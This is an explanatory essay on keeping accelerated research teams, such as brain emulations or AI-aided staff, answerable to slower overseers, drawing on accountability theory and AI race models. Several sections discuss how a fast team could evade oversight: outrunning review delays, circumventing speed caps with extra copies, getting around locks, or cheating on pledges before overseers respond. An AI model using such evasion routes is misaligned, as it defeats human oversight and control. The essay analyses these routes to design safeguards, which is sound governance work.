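# Can fast research teams be kept answerable to slower publics?

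## What does it mean for a fast team to answer to a slow public?

An accelerated team is a research group that gets through far more thought or work in a calendar day than ordinary people do. The idea comes mostly from writing on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and brain emulation, where several authors have proposed running a small group of trusted researchers at high speed so that they can solve dangerous problems before anyone else runs into them. Such a team would act for a public that reads, argues and votes at the usual pace. That public, or the bodies that oversee the team for it, would have to find out what the team is doing, decide whether they approve, and impose consequences if they don't, all while the team keeps working. Political scientists have written at length about how powerful bodies answer to the people they serve, but have mostly assumed that both sides think and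 act at the same speed.

### Kinds of accelerated team

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one. Because an emulation is software, its operator could speed up its thinking by moving it to faster hardware, or make as many copies as the hardware allowed.

No team of enhanced humans exists either. These would be people whose brains have been altered with drugs, genes or implants so that they think much faster. Little has been written about this route. In the online discussion *Digital people could make AI safer*, one contributor suggests that high-bandwidth links between brains and computers might arrive long before emulations do, but that is a guess about which comes first, with no estimate of how fast people with such links would think. An implant would not obviously make living neurons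 signal faster, so enhancement seems more likely to improve people's thinking than to make it a hundred times faster.

People aided by AI are the only kind of accelerated team that already exists. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published figures on its own staff in *When AI builds itself* (2026). In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's newest model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. It also reported that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

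The organization's overall progress has sped up less than that. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, assessed Anthropic in the autumn and found that development was running around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Both figures are in single digits, but they have different baselines because Anthropic's staff already had AI tools a year earlier.

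### Speed ratio and subjective time

The speed ratio, *k*, is the number of days of experience or work that a team gets through in one calendar day. Subjective time is the time the fast team experiences, which equals calendar time, the time the public experiences, multiplied by *k*.

| Calendar time | *k* = 5 | *k* = 100 | *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 5 days | about 3 months | about 2.7 years |
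| One week | 5 weeks | about 1.9 years | about 19 years |
| One year | 5 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |

To the team, the public seems to slow down by the same factor. At *k* = 1,000, a one-hour hearing would seem to last about six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how AI might compress a century of technological change into a decade, illustrates the public's side with a scenario in which the last century's technology arrived on schedule but everyone was awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. That corresponds to a tenfold speedup. With a thousandfold speedup, people would be awake for one minute a day.

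For emulations, *k* measures both experience and work, but for people aided by AI it measures only work. An engineer who uses AI to ship four days' worth of code in one day still has only one day of experience.

### The case for building such a team

The main argument is that running researchers faster multiplies the working time a team gets from a lead over its rivals. Anna Salamon presented it in the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Carl Shulman. Salamon begins with a race to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can), in which each competitor has a reason to give up safety for speed. Salamon says the United States was four years ahead of the next country to build a nuclear bomb. If the leader in the AI race had the same lead, reached emulation first, and owned enough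 hardware to run emulated researchers at 1,000 times human speed, it would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures in those four calendar years.

The multiplication is right, but only for thinking. Experiments that wait on the physical world or on a computer take as long as ever, so a three-month run to train an AI model would feel like 250 years to a team at *k* = 1,000. Salamon counts this partly as a benefit. Emulations speed up along with their computers, so the computers never seem to them to get faster, and they can keep better track of the AI programs they are testing. Still, the team would have to spend most of the 4,000 years on theory.

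There is also no guarantee that the team will use the extra years for safety. Salamon grants that a world with emulations is not stable, because if human researchers can design AGI, simulated ones can design it sooner. The period ends with AGI or with some lasting halt to research. A team at *k* = 1,000 that used its speed to build the dangerous system could finish a four-year project in a day and a half. The lead is therefore worth having only if someone can be confident of how the team will use it, and outsiders can have that confidence only if the team answers to them.

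David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, has a more specific proposal. Alignment researchers work on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, and the usual ways to help them are to slow AI down or make their work more productive. In the dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the organizer presents uploading as a third option, which leaves the researchers as they are but runs them faster. The proposal resembles OpenAI's earlier plan to build an automated alignment scientist, but an upload starts out as a person, so there might be better reason to trust it than a language model. Davidad called it the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding.

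The participants also discussed how it could fail. A scan must record both the shape of the neurons and the density of many different proteins in their membranes, because those proteins govern how a neuron responds. Fluorescent tags may not be able to distinguish enough of them. Davidad thought there was about a 70% chance that these proteins would be a blocker. Another participant worried more that a team might fit its simulations ever more closely to messy biological data without learning which part of the model was wrong.

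### What emulations would cost, and when they might come

Salamon's factor of 1,000 was an assumption about future hardware. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one emulation on present hardware would run at up to about five times real time. It estimates that this would require the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s (Nvidia data-center chips) and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

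The speed of such a simulation is limited because it advances every neuron in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips must finish one step and exchange results before any can begin the next. At five times real time, each step has to fit into 20 microseconds. The arithmetic takes about 11, which leaves about 9 for communication. At ten times real time, each step has to fit into 10 microseconds, which is less than the arithmetic takes. At a hundred times, it has to fit into one microsecond, about as long as a single message takes to cross the network and come back, and adding chips does not shorten that trip.

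At the memo's central figure of $40,000 an hour, ten emulated researchers running around the clock would cost about $3.5 billion a year and live through a combined 50 person-years. A government or a large AI company could afford that, but it would be an odd purchase. Each hour of emulated work would cost 40 to 200 times what the human original charges, and the memo predicts that purpose-built AI will do most of the work better for far less.

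Existing brain simulations run far slower than real time. Researchers at Fudan University ran the largest in 2024 on 14,000 graphics chips, according to Max Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). It covered 86 billion simplified neurons, with wiring partly guessed from a coarse brain scan, and ran at 1/120 of normal speed for about five minutes of biological time. Schons estimates that the first human emulation will come in the late 2040s, with an error of 20 to 50 years, and will cost tens of billions of dollars. Schons expects it to be a generic brain pieced together from many donors, which would not serve the purpose of uploading a particular trusted researcher. The field is also small, with fewer than 500 people worldwide working directly on its goals, according to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*.

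*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* concludes that AGI will probably arrive before whole brain emulation. Even with AGI's help, growing neurons, testing the method on mice and scanning a human brain would take at least six months, and more plausibly one or several years. A team of emulations meant to prepare the world for AGI would then arrive after it. According to the memo, emulations would have a serious role mainly if governments halted AI development worldwide for long enough for emulation technology to mature.

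A ratio of 5 is thus the top of a current engineering estimate, while 100 and 1,000 are speculative. Special-purpose chips or a much simplified model of the brain might beat the estimate, but nobody has shown how to reach 100 or 1,000 while keeping the person intact. The high ratios are still useful because they show some difficulties that are easy to miss at a ratio of 2 or 4.

### What it is to be answerable

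Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a minister, a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Scholars still use this definition, which is narrower than the frequent use of "accountability" as general praise for good government. Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) condenses the definition to transparency, answerability and sanctionability.

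Two features of the definition matter for fast teams. First, Bovens argues that publishing information is not enough, because no particular body is guaranteed to examine it. Second, actors account for what they have already done. Consulting people beforehand may be valuable, but Bovens does not class it as accountability. The more recent *An Interactionist View of Accountability* allows that a forum may watch while the actor works, but still places the accounting basically after the fact.

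Speed first makes transparency harder, because a faster team produces more work to check. If a team has *N* members running at speed ratio *k*, and one overseer can check *r* person-days of work in a calendar day, keeping up takes *Nk/r* overseers. A team of ten whose overseers can each check ten person-days a day needs five overseers at *k* = 5 and 1,000 at *k* = 1,000. Something similar is already visible in ordinary engineering. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Overseers can use summaries instead, but then they depend on whoever writes them.

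Rivalry also restricts what the public sees. Before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. Two months earlier, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had offered the public measures of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. By Bovens's test, these measures supply the first part of accountability. The rest requires a specific body that can question the company about the numbers and act on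 the answers.

Justification suffers more from delay than from volume, and extra staff do not remove the delay. If a review takes *d* calendar days, the team lives through *k* × *d* days before it gets the result, however many people share the reading. A month's deliberation lasts five months for a team at *k* = 5. At *k* = 1,000 it lasts more than 80 years, and the people who made the decision would struggle to remember it. Legislatures are slower than review panels. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares AI and politics to Tolkien's hobbits trying to rouse Treebeard, a tree-like creature who needs a whole day to greet a neighbor, and notes that Congress can take several years to act. He also accepts that the slowness is often justified, because governments have grave powers that they should not use hastily.

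Overseers may also be unable to follow a justification once they have it. Central banks are Rost's example of experts who answer to non-experts with some success. Legislators, with economists on their staff, can check inflation against the target and judge the testimony they hear. Rost argues that this breaks down when the agent is an AI far more capable than its overseers, because they could not follow its reasoning however long they spent on it. A fast team of human minds is a milder case. Its reasoning is like a very long legal opinion, which any reader could follow with enough time, but the overseers don't have that time. A team that has studied a subject for 19 subjective years since last week's hearing knows things its questioners have had no chance to learn, so a large enough gap in speed also creates a gap in competence.

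Consequences, the last part of the definition, affect behaviour when people expect them. An official who foresees an inquiry next year behaves better today. For a team at *k* = 1,000, next year is a thousand subjective years away. Someone who cared 1% less about each further subjective year would give a penalty at that distance less than a ten-thousandth of its full weight, whereas at *k* = 5 the same person would still give it about 95%. Harm may also be irreparable by the time a forum reaches its judgement. Bovens counts a veto among the possible consequences, and a veto that overseers use before the team acts avoids this difficulty, provided the team waits for it.

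At ordinary speeds, one strong part of accountability can make up for a weak one. A central bank that explains itself badly can still have its governor replaced at the next appointment. Rost expects the parts to fail together under an extreme gap in capability, since they all rely on the overseers' ability to judge for themselves. Delay has a similar effect at speed ratios in the hundreds, when the information, the questions and the penalties all arrive too late. It does not yet have that effect at the ratios AI-aided teams have reached, where a company that withholds evidence from an evaluator can still be penalized by a regulator or a court.

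### Value drift

A team may promise, before it starts, to do as its overseers say. Even if the promise is sincere and the overseers have known the members for years, value drift, a gradual change in what a person or group cares about, can make it unreliable. Few people have exactly the same priorities at fifty as they had at thirty. At *k* = 1,000, team members would live through about 19 years in a week, with almost nobody but one another to talk to. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes an uploaded human as very powerful, through fast and self-modifying thought, and disconnected from humanity.

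Emulations could also change in ways that ordinary people do not. The rules by which a brain's connections change with experience are the least understood part of the science. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares getting them slightly wrong to long-term drug use, where the person stays recognizable but their learning, emotional control and personality shift. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that if engineers fill the gaps with machine learning, the result might pass for human over 30 seconds and then slowly become something else. Salamon adds that deliberate editing could quickly make a brain inhuman, and that competition can erode values that do not help anyone win. Restoring an emulation from an earlier saved copy might undo such changes, but it would also erase what the person had learned since.

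All of this is untested, because there is no emulation to observe. Drift also need not be for the worse, since a team might come to care about different things because it had understood something the public had not. But the change would still have happened without the public's agreement, and the public could tell insight from corruption only by examining it slowly, which the speed gap makes hard. People aided by AI mostly avoid this part of the problem because they live among everyone else and at the same pace. Their overseers still face the backlog and the delay.

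### Ways of binding a fast team

Five mechanisms might keep a team answerable to its overseers without relying on its word alone. A speed cap limits how fast the team may run, or how quickly it may move from one generation of work to the next. A synchronization point is a stop where the team must wait until its overseers have caught up and agreed to let it continue. Check-ins are reports or inspections scheduled in advance, and work continues while they take place. Rotation regularly returns members to life at normal speed so that they keep sharing the public's experience. Under enforcement by a dominant coalition, a group of actors with enough combined power imposes the rules on everyone, including any rival that would otherwise catch up while the team waited.

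## What makes a commitment last when a rival does not share it?

Each of these mechanisms is a commitment, an arrangement made in advance so that a later breach is impossible, visible or damaging to whoever is responsible. An accelerated team has good reason to accept a commitment at the start, since the public might not let it run otherwise. The team may later have good reason to break the commitment, especially if a rival that accepted no limits is catching up. Economists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly in governments, firms and trade unions, and newer models apply their ideas to races between AI developers.

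### Promises, penalties and locks

People can sometimes gain by giving up some of their freedom, as Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Refusing to go higher achieves little if the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer. But the buyer could sign an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to them, so a seller who sees the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

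The buyer uses a commitment to squeeze the other side, while a fast team would use one to reassure it. Schelling calls this second kind of commitment a promise. Two parties need a promise whenever their agreement leaves one of them an incentive to cheat. The ability to make one is valuable, so Schelling counts the right to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. Without that right, a company would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract. A kidnapper may want to free a prisoner who would gladly swear to keep quiet, but the two may find no way to make the oath believable.

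A promise backed by reputation alone works only when others can see a breach and the promiser wants to deal with them again. A penalty, such as a bond that the team forfeits, makes a breach more expensive. But the team may still accept the loss if the prize is large enough, and whoever holds the bond may agree to release the team from it. In the house example, the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet.

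A physical lock removes the choice to break a commitment. Schelling mentions the time locks on bank vaults, and trucks with signs announcing that the driver does not control the alarm and lock, so threatening the driver is pointless. For a team of emulations, the equivalent would be a hardware limit on speed that neither the team nor its operator could lift before a set date.

Locks have drawbacks too. The team can put pressure on anyone who keeps a key for emergencies, but if nobody keeps one, the lock stays shut even when opening it would be wise. A fast team also has more time to look for a way around the lock. At *k* = 1,000, it has the equivalent of decades for every month the lock is meant to hold.

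Schelling also explains how to make promises easier to keep. One way is to tie them to something observable, even if it isn't exactly what matters. An employer who cannot observe a salesman's effort pays a commission on sales. Overseers who cannot observe a team's intentions could likewise limit its chips and electricity. Another way is to divide a large exchange into small steps. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided the other does, both are tempted to cheat, but if they take turns making small gifts, neither risks more than one small gift. This helps only if each side can react between steps, but a team at *k* = 1,000 does a year of work in under nine hours.

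### Why overseers might let a breach pass

A penalty also depends on somebody being willing to impose it when the time comes. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why even a well-meaning and far-sighted authority may not be. Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain. Its best plan is to announce that it will never build dams there. But once the houses are there, building dams is the better choice. People foresee this, so they build the houses, and the government builds the dams. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, society gains by letting everyone use it freely, but a government that acted on this would soon see fewer inventions.

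Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if it is the best choice at every date, given what has already happened. In their two-period example, a consistent policymaker in the second period weighs only the effects still to come. A policymaker choosing the best plan at the start would also weigh how people's expectations about the second period affect their behaviour in the first. The two policies are the same only if expectations don't affect early behaviour or early behaviour doesn't affect the outcome. A rule that removes the later choice, such as a law against building on the flood plain, helps more than thinking further ahead, which adds nothing because the policymaker already considers the whole future.

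Overseers of a fast team face the same problem as the government. Before the work begins, their best plan is to announce that they will shut the team down if it skips a review. Suppose the team then skips a review when it is days from a valuable result and a rival is close behind. Shutting it down would not undo the breach and would give the rival the lead. If the team expects its overseers to reason this way, the threat does not deter it.

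### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much caution teams give up under competition. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

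A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *μ* measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, which is a small gain if capabilities range from 0 to 10 but a decisive one if they range from 0 to 0.1.

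Each team picks the safety level that is best for it, given what the others pick. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But it also adds a risk *ε* of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

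*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Doubling the number of teams, or their enmity, halves the safety level.

If teams know their own capability but not the others', weaker teams take more risks, and a team with capability *c* chooses a safety level *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1). If all teams know one another's capabilities, only the gap between the top two matters. The leader chooses a safety level equal to that gap divided by *e*, the highest level that gives the runner-up no reason to undercut it. The model's formulas give the following probabilities of disaster at *μ* = 2.

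| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk. More teams usually increase it. But if teams know only their own capability, and capability matters a great deal, an extra team can reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble and the extra team makes a weak one less likely to win. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reached a similar result about the number of competitors in 2026, showing that splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

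Submitting to slow overseers slows a team down just as precautions do, so *s* can also represent how far a team is willing to be answerable. On that reading, a team can accept a good deal of oversight when it has a comfortable lead, but very little in a close race. More surprisingly, telling rivals where they stand appears to make them more reckless. That result depends on each team choosing only once, without being able to react to what the others do.

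### When voluntary commitments spread

In a second group of models, developers copy whoever is doing well. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) builds on the race model from *To regulate or not* (2019). Two developers choose between working safely and unsafely. Working safely lowers a developer's payoff in every round. Working unsafely avoids that loss and is *v* times as fast, but an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything. The prize for winning is much larger than anything the developers earn along the way.

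The result depends on the probability of disaster and on *v*, the speed of unsafe work relative to safe work. When the probability is below 1 − 1/*v*, the developers take the risk and do better as a group by taking it. Above 1 − 1/(3*v*), safe work prevails without any help. In between, the developers would do better as a group if everyone were safe, but unsafe work spreads anyway. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, this middle range runs from 33% to 78%. The group's payoff counts only the developers' own gains and losses, so a public that would also suffer from a disaster would want safe work even when the probability is well below 33%.

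One remedy, explored in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), is to let developers punish anyone who works unsafely by slowing them down, though this also slows the punisher. Punishment helps in the middle range, but when it slows the offender a lot and the punisher only a little, it also discourages risks worth taking. Han and colleagues therefore add a pledge. Before the race, two developers may agree to work safely, and the pledge holds only if both accept. Developers aren't punished for refusing, but if one pledges and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution slows it down.

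In simulations with 100 developers, those who openly refuse the pledge dominate when the risk is low. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the winners are developers who pledge, keep their word and punish cheats. At higher risk, developers who work safely without a pledge take over. Punishment has to slow the cheat more than the punisher. When it slows both equally, some developers who pledge falsely survive.

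The pledge spreads largely because it is conditional. Developers willing to make the pledge work unsafely against anyone who refuses it, so a refuser gains no advantage over them. A fast team that bound itself regardless of what its rivals did would lose this protection. The model may be too optimistic for AI, which has only a few leading developers and where the race might happen only once, leaving little time for good habits to spread by imitation. However, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that most such models assume the winner takes everything, and that joint safety testing or profit-sharing agreements could make the race less fierce.

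### When rivals can watch each other

Real developers can change speed when they see what a rival is doing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can each move at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge, and it would end both firms' profits, so even a selfish firm has some reason to slow down.

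A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own progress and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. *λ* is roughly the average rate at which disasters would strike if the firms raced forever. If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot keep to a safe pace together, because either would gain by abandoning it. If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, a firm no longer gains by always racing, even against a rival that does. Between these values, the firms can sustain either racing or restraint, depending on what each expects of the other.

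In this middle range, both firms would prefer restraint, but neither can achieve it alone. In one worked example, a leader slows to the safe pace while its rival keeps racing, then speeds up again when the rival draws level. The leader's payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced throughout, and this small loss is enough to make a profit-seeking firm race.

Secrecy makes restraint harder still. When the risk is intermediate and firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, they can keep to a safe pace only if the delay is short enough, because a longer one lets a cheat build a larger lead before the other responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same economists, looks at firms that cannot restart once they stop. When news of a stop travels too slowly, both may go on until disaster strikes, even if each would have stopped had it known that the other would follow. But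 at middling levels of trust, faster news can lead each firm to wait for the other to stop first, and early stopping returns only when detection becomes faster still.

These results concern a different kind of information from the kind Armstrong and colleagues found dangerous. Teams in their model learn how close the race is and can only adjust how much risk they take, whereas firms in the newer models learn how their rivals are behaving and can respond. Overseers might therefore do well to publicize breaches but say less about who is ahead. Even good verification may not be enough near the end of the race. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a developer that sees its rival about to win may rush out an unsafe system unless the two have agreed to share the prize.

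### How long a lead lasts

Before accepting a limit, a leading team would want to know how long it could comply before its rival caught up. Suppose both teams have the same full speed, the leader is *L* months ahead, and its commitment cuts it to a fraction *f* of that speed. Every month the rival makes a month's progress and the leader makes *f* of a month's, so the gap shrinks by 1 − *f*. The rival draws level after

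*t* = *L*/(1 − *f*) months.

If the leader slows to half speed, a three-month lead lasts six months, and in that time the leader still does three months' worth of full-speed work. The lead lasts three months if the leader stops completely and 30 months if it works at 90% of full speed.

A leader close to its goal may also reach it before the rival does, even after slowing down. If the leader has *W* months of full-speed work left and slows to a fraction *f* of full speed, it needs *W*/*f* months. A rival *L* months behind, working at full speed, needs *W* + *L* months. The leader finishes first if *f* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *L*). With a three-month lead and a year's work left, it would have to keep working at more than 80% of full speed.

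The formula assumes that both teams are on the same path, that neither changes its full speed, and that the rival learns nothing from the leader. *f* is a fraction of progress, not resources. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), quadrupling research computing power only doubles the pace of research, so a team at half speed would be using a quarter of its usual research computing power.

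Compounding does not necessarily change the answer. If a team's pace depends only on how far it has already got, as when better AI speeds up AI research, both teams still travel the same path, and the rival still gains 1 − *f* months every month. Growth that continues whether or not a team makes progress is different. Computing power may keep expanding while the leader holds back, so that each month of the rival's catch-up is worth more than the months in which the leader built its lead. If research capacity grows at a rate *γ* for both teams, the time becomes

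*t* = (1/*γ*) ln[1 + (1 − e^(−*γL*))/(1 − *f*)].

If capacity doubles every year, as in Gan's scenario, the six months shrink to 4.8. For a six-month lead and a complete halt, the formula gives 4.4 months, which matches Gan's figure for a follower with as much computing power as the leader.

A rival that does research as fast as the leader catches up sooner if it also copies. But if it has been keeping pace only by copying, it slows down as it gets closer, because there is less left to copy. Suppose copying closes a share *δ* of the gap each month, and the rival's own research runs at a fraction *a* of the leader's full speed. The rival catches up after (1/*δ*) ln[1 + *δL*/(*a* − *f*)] months, or never if *f* is at least *a*.

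| Three-month lead, leader at half speed | Months until the rival draws level |
|---|---|
| Equal speeds, no copying | 6.0 |
| The same, with research capacity doubling every year | 4.8 |
| Rival equally fast on its own, and copies 10.6% of the gap each month | 4.6 |
| Rival keeps pace only with the help of that copying | 9.6 |

The copying rate comes from Gan's scenario, in which one country is six months behind another and at first gets 81% of its progress from copying. If the leader halted, the follower would take 12 months to catch up. Gan chose these numbers to fit a scenario and did not measure them. Still, they show why a leader should find out where its rival's progress comes from before deciding how much oversight it can accept.

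### Four tests for a commitment

Based on these models, four questions seem worth asking about any mechanism for holding a fast team to a commitment: whether outsiders can see a breach, how far complying would set the team back against a rival, whether a team that cheats could win before anyone responds, and whether someone is able and willing to punish cheating.

Reputations, penalties and conditional pledges all depend on others being able to see whether a team has kept its commitment, so visibility comes first. Some rules are easier to check than others. An inspector can count chips or read an electricity meter, but has no instrument for telling whether a team still cares about the same things as last year. A lock depends less on detection, but overseers still need to know that the team has not got around it.

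The catch-up formula can be used to estimate how fast a team loses its lead by following a rule that its rival does not. A rule that slows the team by a tenth reduces the lead slowly, while one that slows it by nine-tenths reduces the lead almost as fast as stopping work would. If the rival accepts the same rule, the team keeps its lead, and the main drawback is that results arrive later.

The third question is about time. Let *D* be the number of days overseers need to notice a breach and *R* the number they need to act. If the breach takes *X* days of work, plus *E* days for experiments that thinking cannot speed up, they are in time only when

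*D* + *R* < *X*/*k* + *E*.

Suppose the cheating requires ten years of work and no experiments. At a speed ratio of *k* = 5 it takes two years, at *k* = 100 about 37 days, and at *k* = 1,000 less than four days. Overseers who need a month to notice and another to act would be in time only if the ratio were below about 61. Slow experiments help the overseers, because they can stop a team while it waits three months for a training run, however fast it thinks.

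A commitment can last even if overseers are not certain to catch a cheat. In Gan's model, two countries agree to pause AI development, and each can secretly resume. A country gets 2.5 from complying, 3.2 from cheating successfully, and 1.0 if the other catches it and restarts. With these payoffs, which Gan chose for illustration, a 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unattractive. If a cheating country needs 12 months to catch up, inspections can provide that chance even if they would take 31 months on average to detect the cheating.

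But the monitoring required is inversely proportional to the time available. If a cheat could win a hundred times sooner, inspectors would have to find breaches at a hundred times the rate. In Gan's example, the countries stop being willing to pay for the monitoring once the available time falls below 6.9 months, so a cheat that worked only twice as fast would end the agreement. Growing computing power similarly cuts the follower's catch-up time, from 12 months to 8.6 after a year of pause and to 5.7 after two, and the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months of pause. A fast team's overseers would start with far less time than these countries.

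Finally, punishment requires someone with the power and the motive to punish. A team that has already won may be impossible to punish. Before then, the flood-plain problem arises, because punishing often hurts the punisher. Gan's countries punish by restarting their own programs, which makes sense only if regaining their position is worth the added expense and danger, as it is in the main example. But when Gan puts the chance of catastrophe in a renewed race at 80%, as in the underlying scenario, a leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating. Its threat to restart is not credible for about the first six months, until safety research has made a race less deadly. A government that relies on a fast team's discoveries could be just as reluctant to shut that team down.

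### Competition between jurisdictions

How much a party gives up by complying matters for countries as well as teams. Carl Shulman argued this in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), starting from the fact that emulations are easy to copy and delete. An operator could save an emulation when it was rested and alert, run a copy for one short task, then delete that copy and use a fresh one for the next. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold on short tasks. Because it would mean deleting enormous numbers of copies, it would suit emulations that did not mind being replaced. Groups of such emulations could also experiment on thousands of copies to find better ways of teaching or altering them, and keep only the most successful.

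A country might forbid all this, but standard economic models suggest that an economy of emulations could double every few weeks. At that pace, Shulman argues, a country without the rules could soon hold most of the world's economic and military power. Countries with the rules would have to drop them or be overtaken, perhaps by force, unless a global authority could hold every country to the same rules. A society of replaceable copies might also be more willing to go to war, since it could see losing 90% of its members as routine.

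This pressure could be much stronger when economies grow quickly. Suppose a rule lengthens the doubling time of one of two equal economies from three weeks to four. After a year, the other economy would be 20 times as large. If the rule instead lengthened a doubling time of 20 years to 25, the difference after a year would be less than 1%, and the country with the rule would have decades to reconsider.

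The argument depends on emulations being cheap enough to take over most work, which they would not be on present hardware. It also matters whether a rule reduces output once or slows growth, a distinction that parallels Shulman's between one-time gains in output and improvements that build on one another. A rule that cut output by 10% once without slowing growth would put an economy that doubles every three weeks only about three days behind, which a country could probably tolerate. A rule that slowed the research on which growth depends would be much harder to keep, and limits on fast research teams are likely to do that.

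## Would a cap on speed hold?

A speed cap addresses the cause of the problem, which is the gap between the team's pace and the public's. But it also slows the research, so the team always has a reason to get around it, either by expanding in ways the cap doesn't cover or by secretly exceeding it.

### What overseers could limit

The simplest cap would limit the speed ratio of each mind. Overseers could instead limit the team's total computing power, the number of copies it runs, or the rate at which one generation of work follows another. A generation is a round of research whose results serve as tools for the next round, such as when one AI model helps engineers build its successor. The legal speed limit that American lawmakers have proposed for AI research would likewise limit the pace of advances rather than how fast people think.

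| What overseers cap | What the team can expand instead |
|---|---|
| Speed of each mind | Number of copies |
| Number of copies | Speed of each copy |
| Total computing power | Efficiency of the software, or speed at the expense of numbers |
| Rate of new generations | Amount of progress in each generation |

Under a limit on total computing power, a team could still replace a hundred minds at normal speed with one at a hundred times normal speed, which overseers would find much harder to follow. Under a limit on new generations, the team could make larger improvements in each one, and overseers would have to decide when a large improvement to an existing model counts as a new model. A cap on speed combined with a cap on copies would be harder to get around, because the team could then get more done only by working better.

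### More copies in place of faster ones

The essay *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* examines this exchange through a room in a Japanese cartoon, where a year passes inside for every day outside. A company could put a server in the room and collect a year's computing the next day. But if the job splits into independent parts, as guessing passwords does, the company could get the same result by running 365 ordinary servers for a day. The room would help only with jobs in which each step depends on the result of the one before. Some valuable optimization problems are like this, though fast approximate methods often handle them well enough.

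Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much the order of steps matters. Suppose a team has to do a share *q* of a project in sequence, while its members can divide the rest evenly. Then *N* copies at speed ratio *k* finish the project

*S* = *k*/(*q* + (1 − *q*)/*N*)

times as fast as one person at normal speed. The table compares two teams that get through the same total amount of thought each day.

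| Share of the work that must go in sequence | 1,000 copies at *k* = 5 | 5 copies at *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 times as fast | 5,000 times as fast |
| 1% | 455 | 4,808 |
| 10% | 50 | 3,571 |
| 50% | 10 | 1,667 |

A team could make up for a cap on speed almost entirely by adding copies if it is searching through thousands of candidate designs, but not if it is building a long theory in which each result depends on the last. The law also overstates how fast large teams can work, because it ignores the time members spend explaining their findings to one another.

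A cap on speed eases the problems of delay and drift even if teams make up for it by running more copies. Members of a team of a thousand copies at *k* = 5 live through far less time while they wait for a review than members of a team of five copies at *k* = 1,000. They therefore have less time to drift away from the public's values, although there are many more of them to watch. But both teams produce the same amount for overseers to read, so the backlog is just as long. To reduce it, overseers would need a limit on copies or computing power as well.

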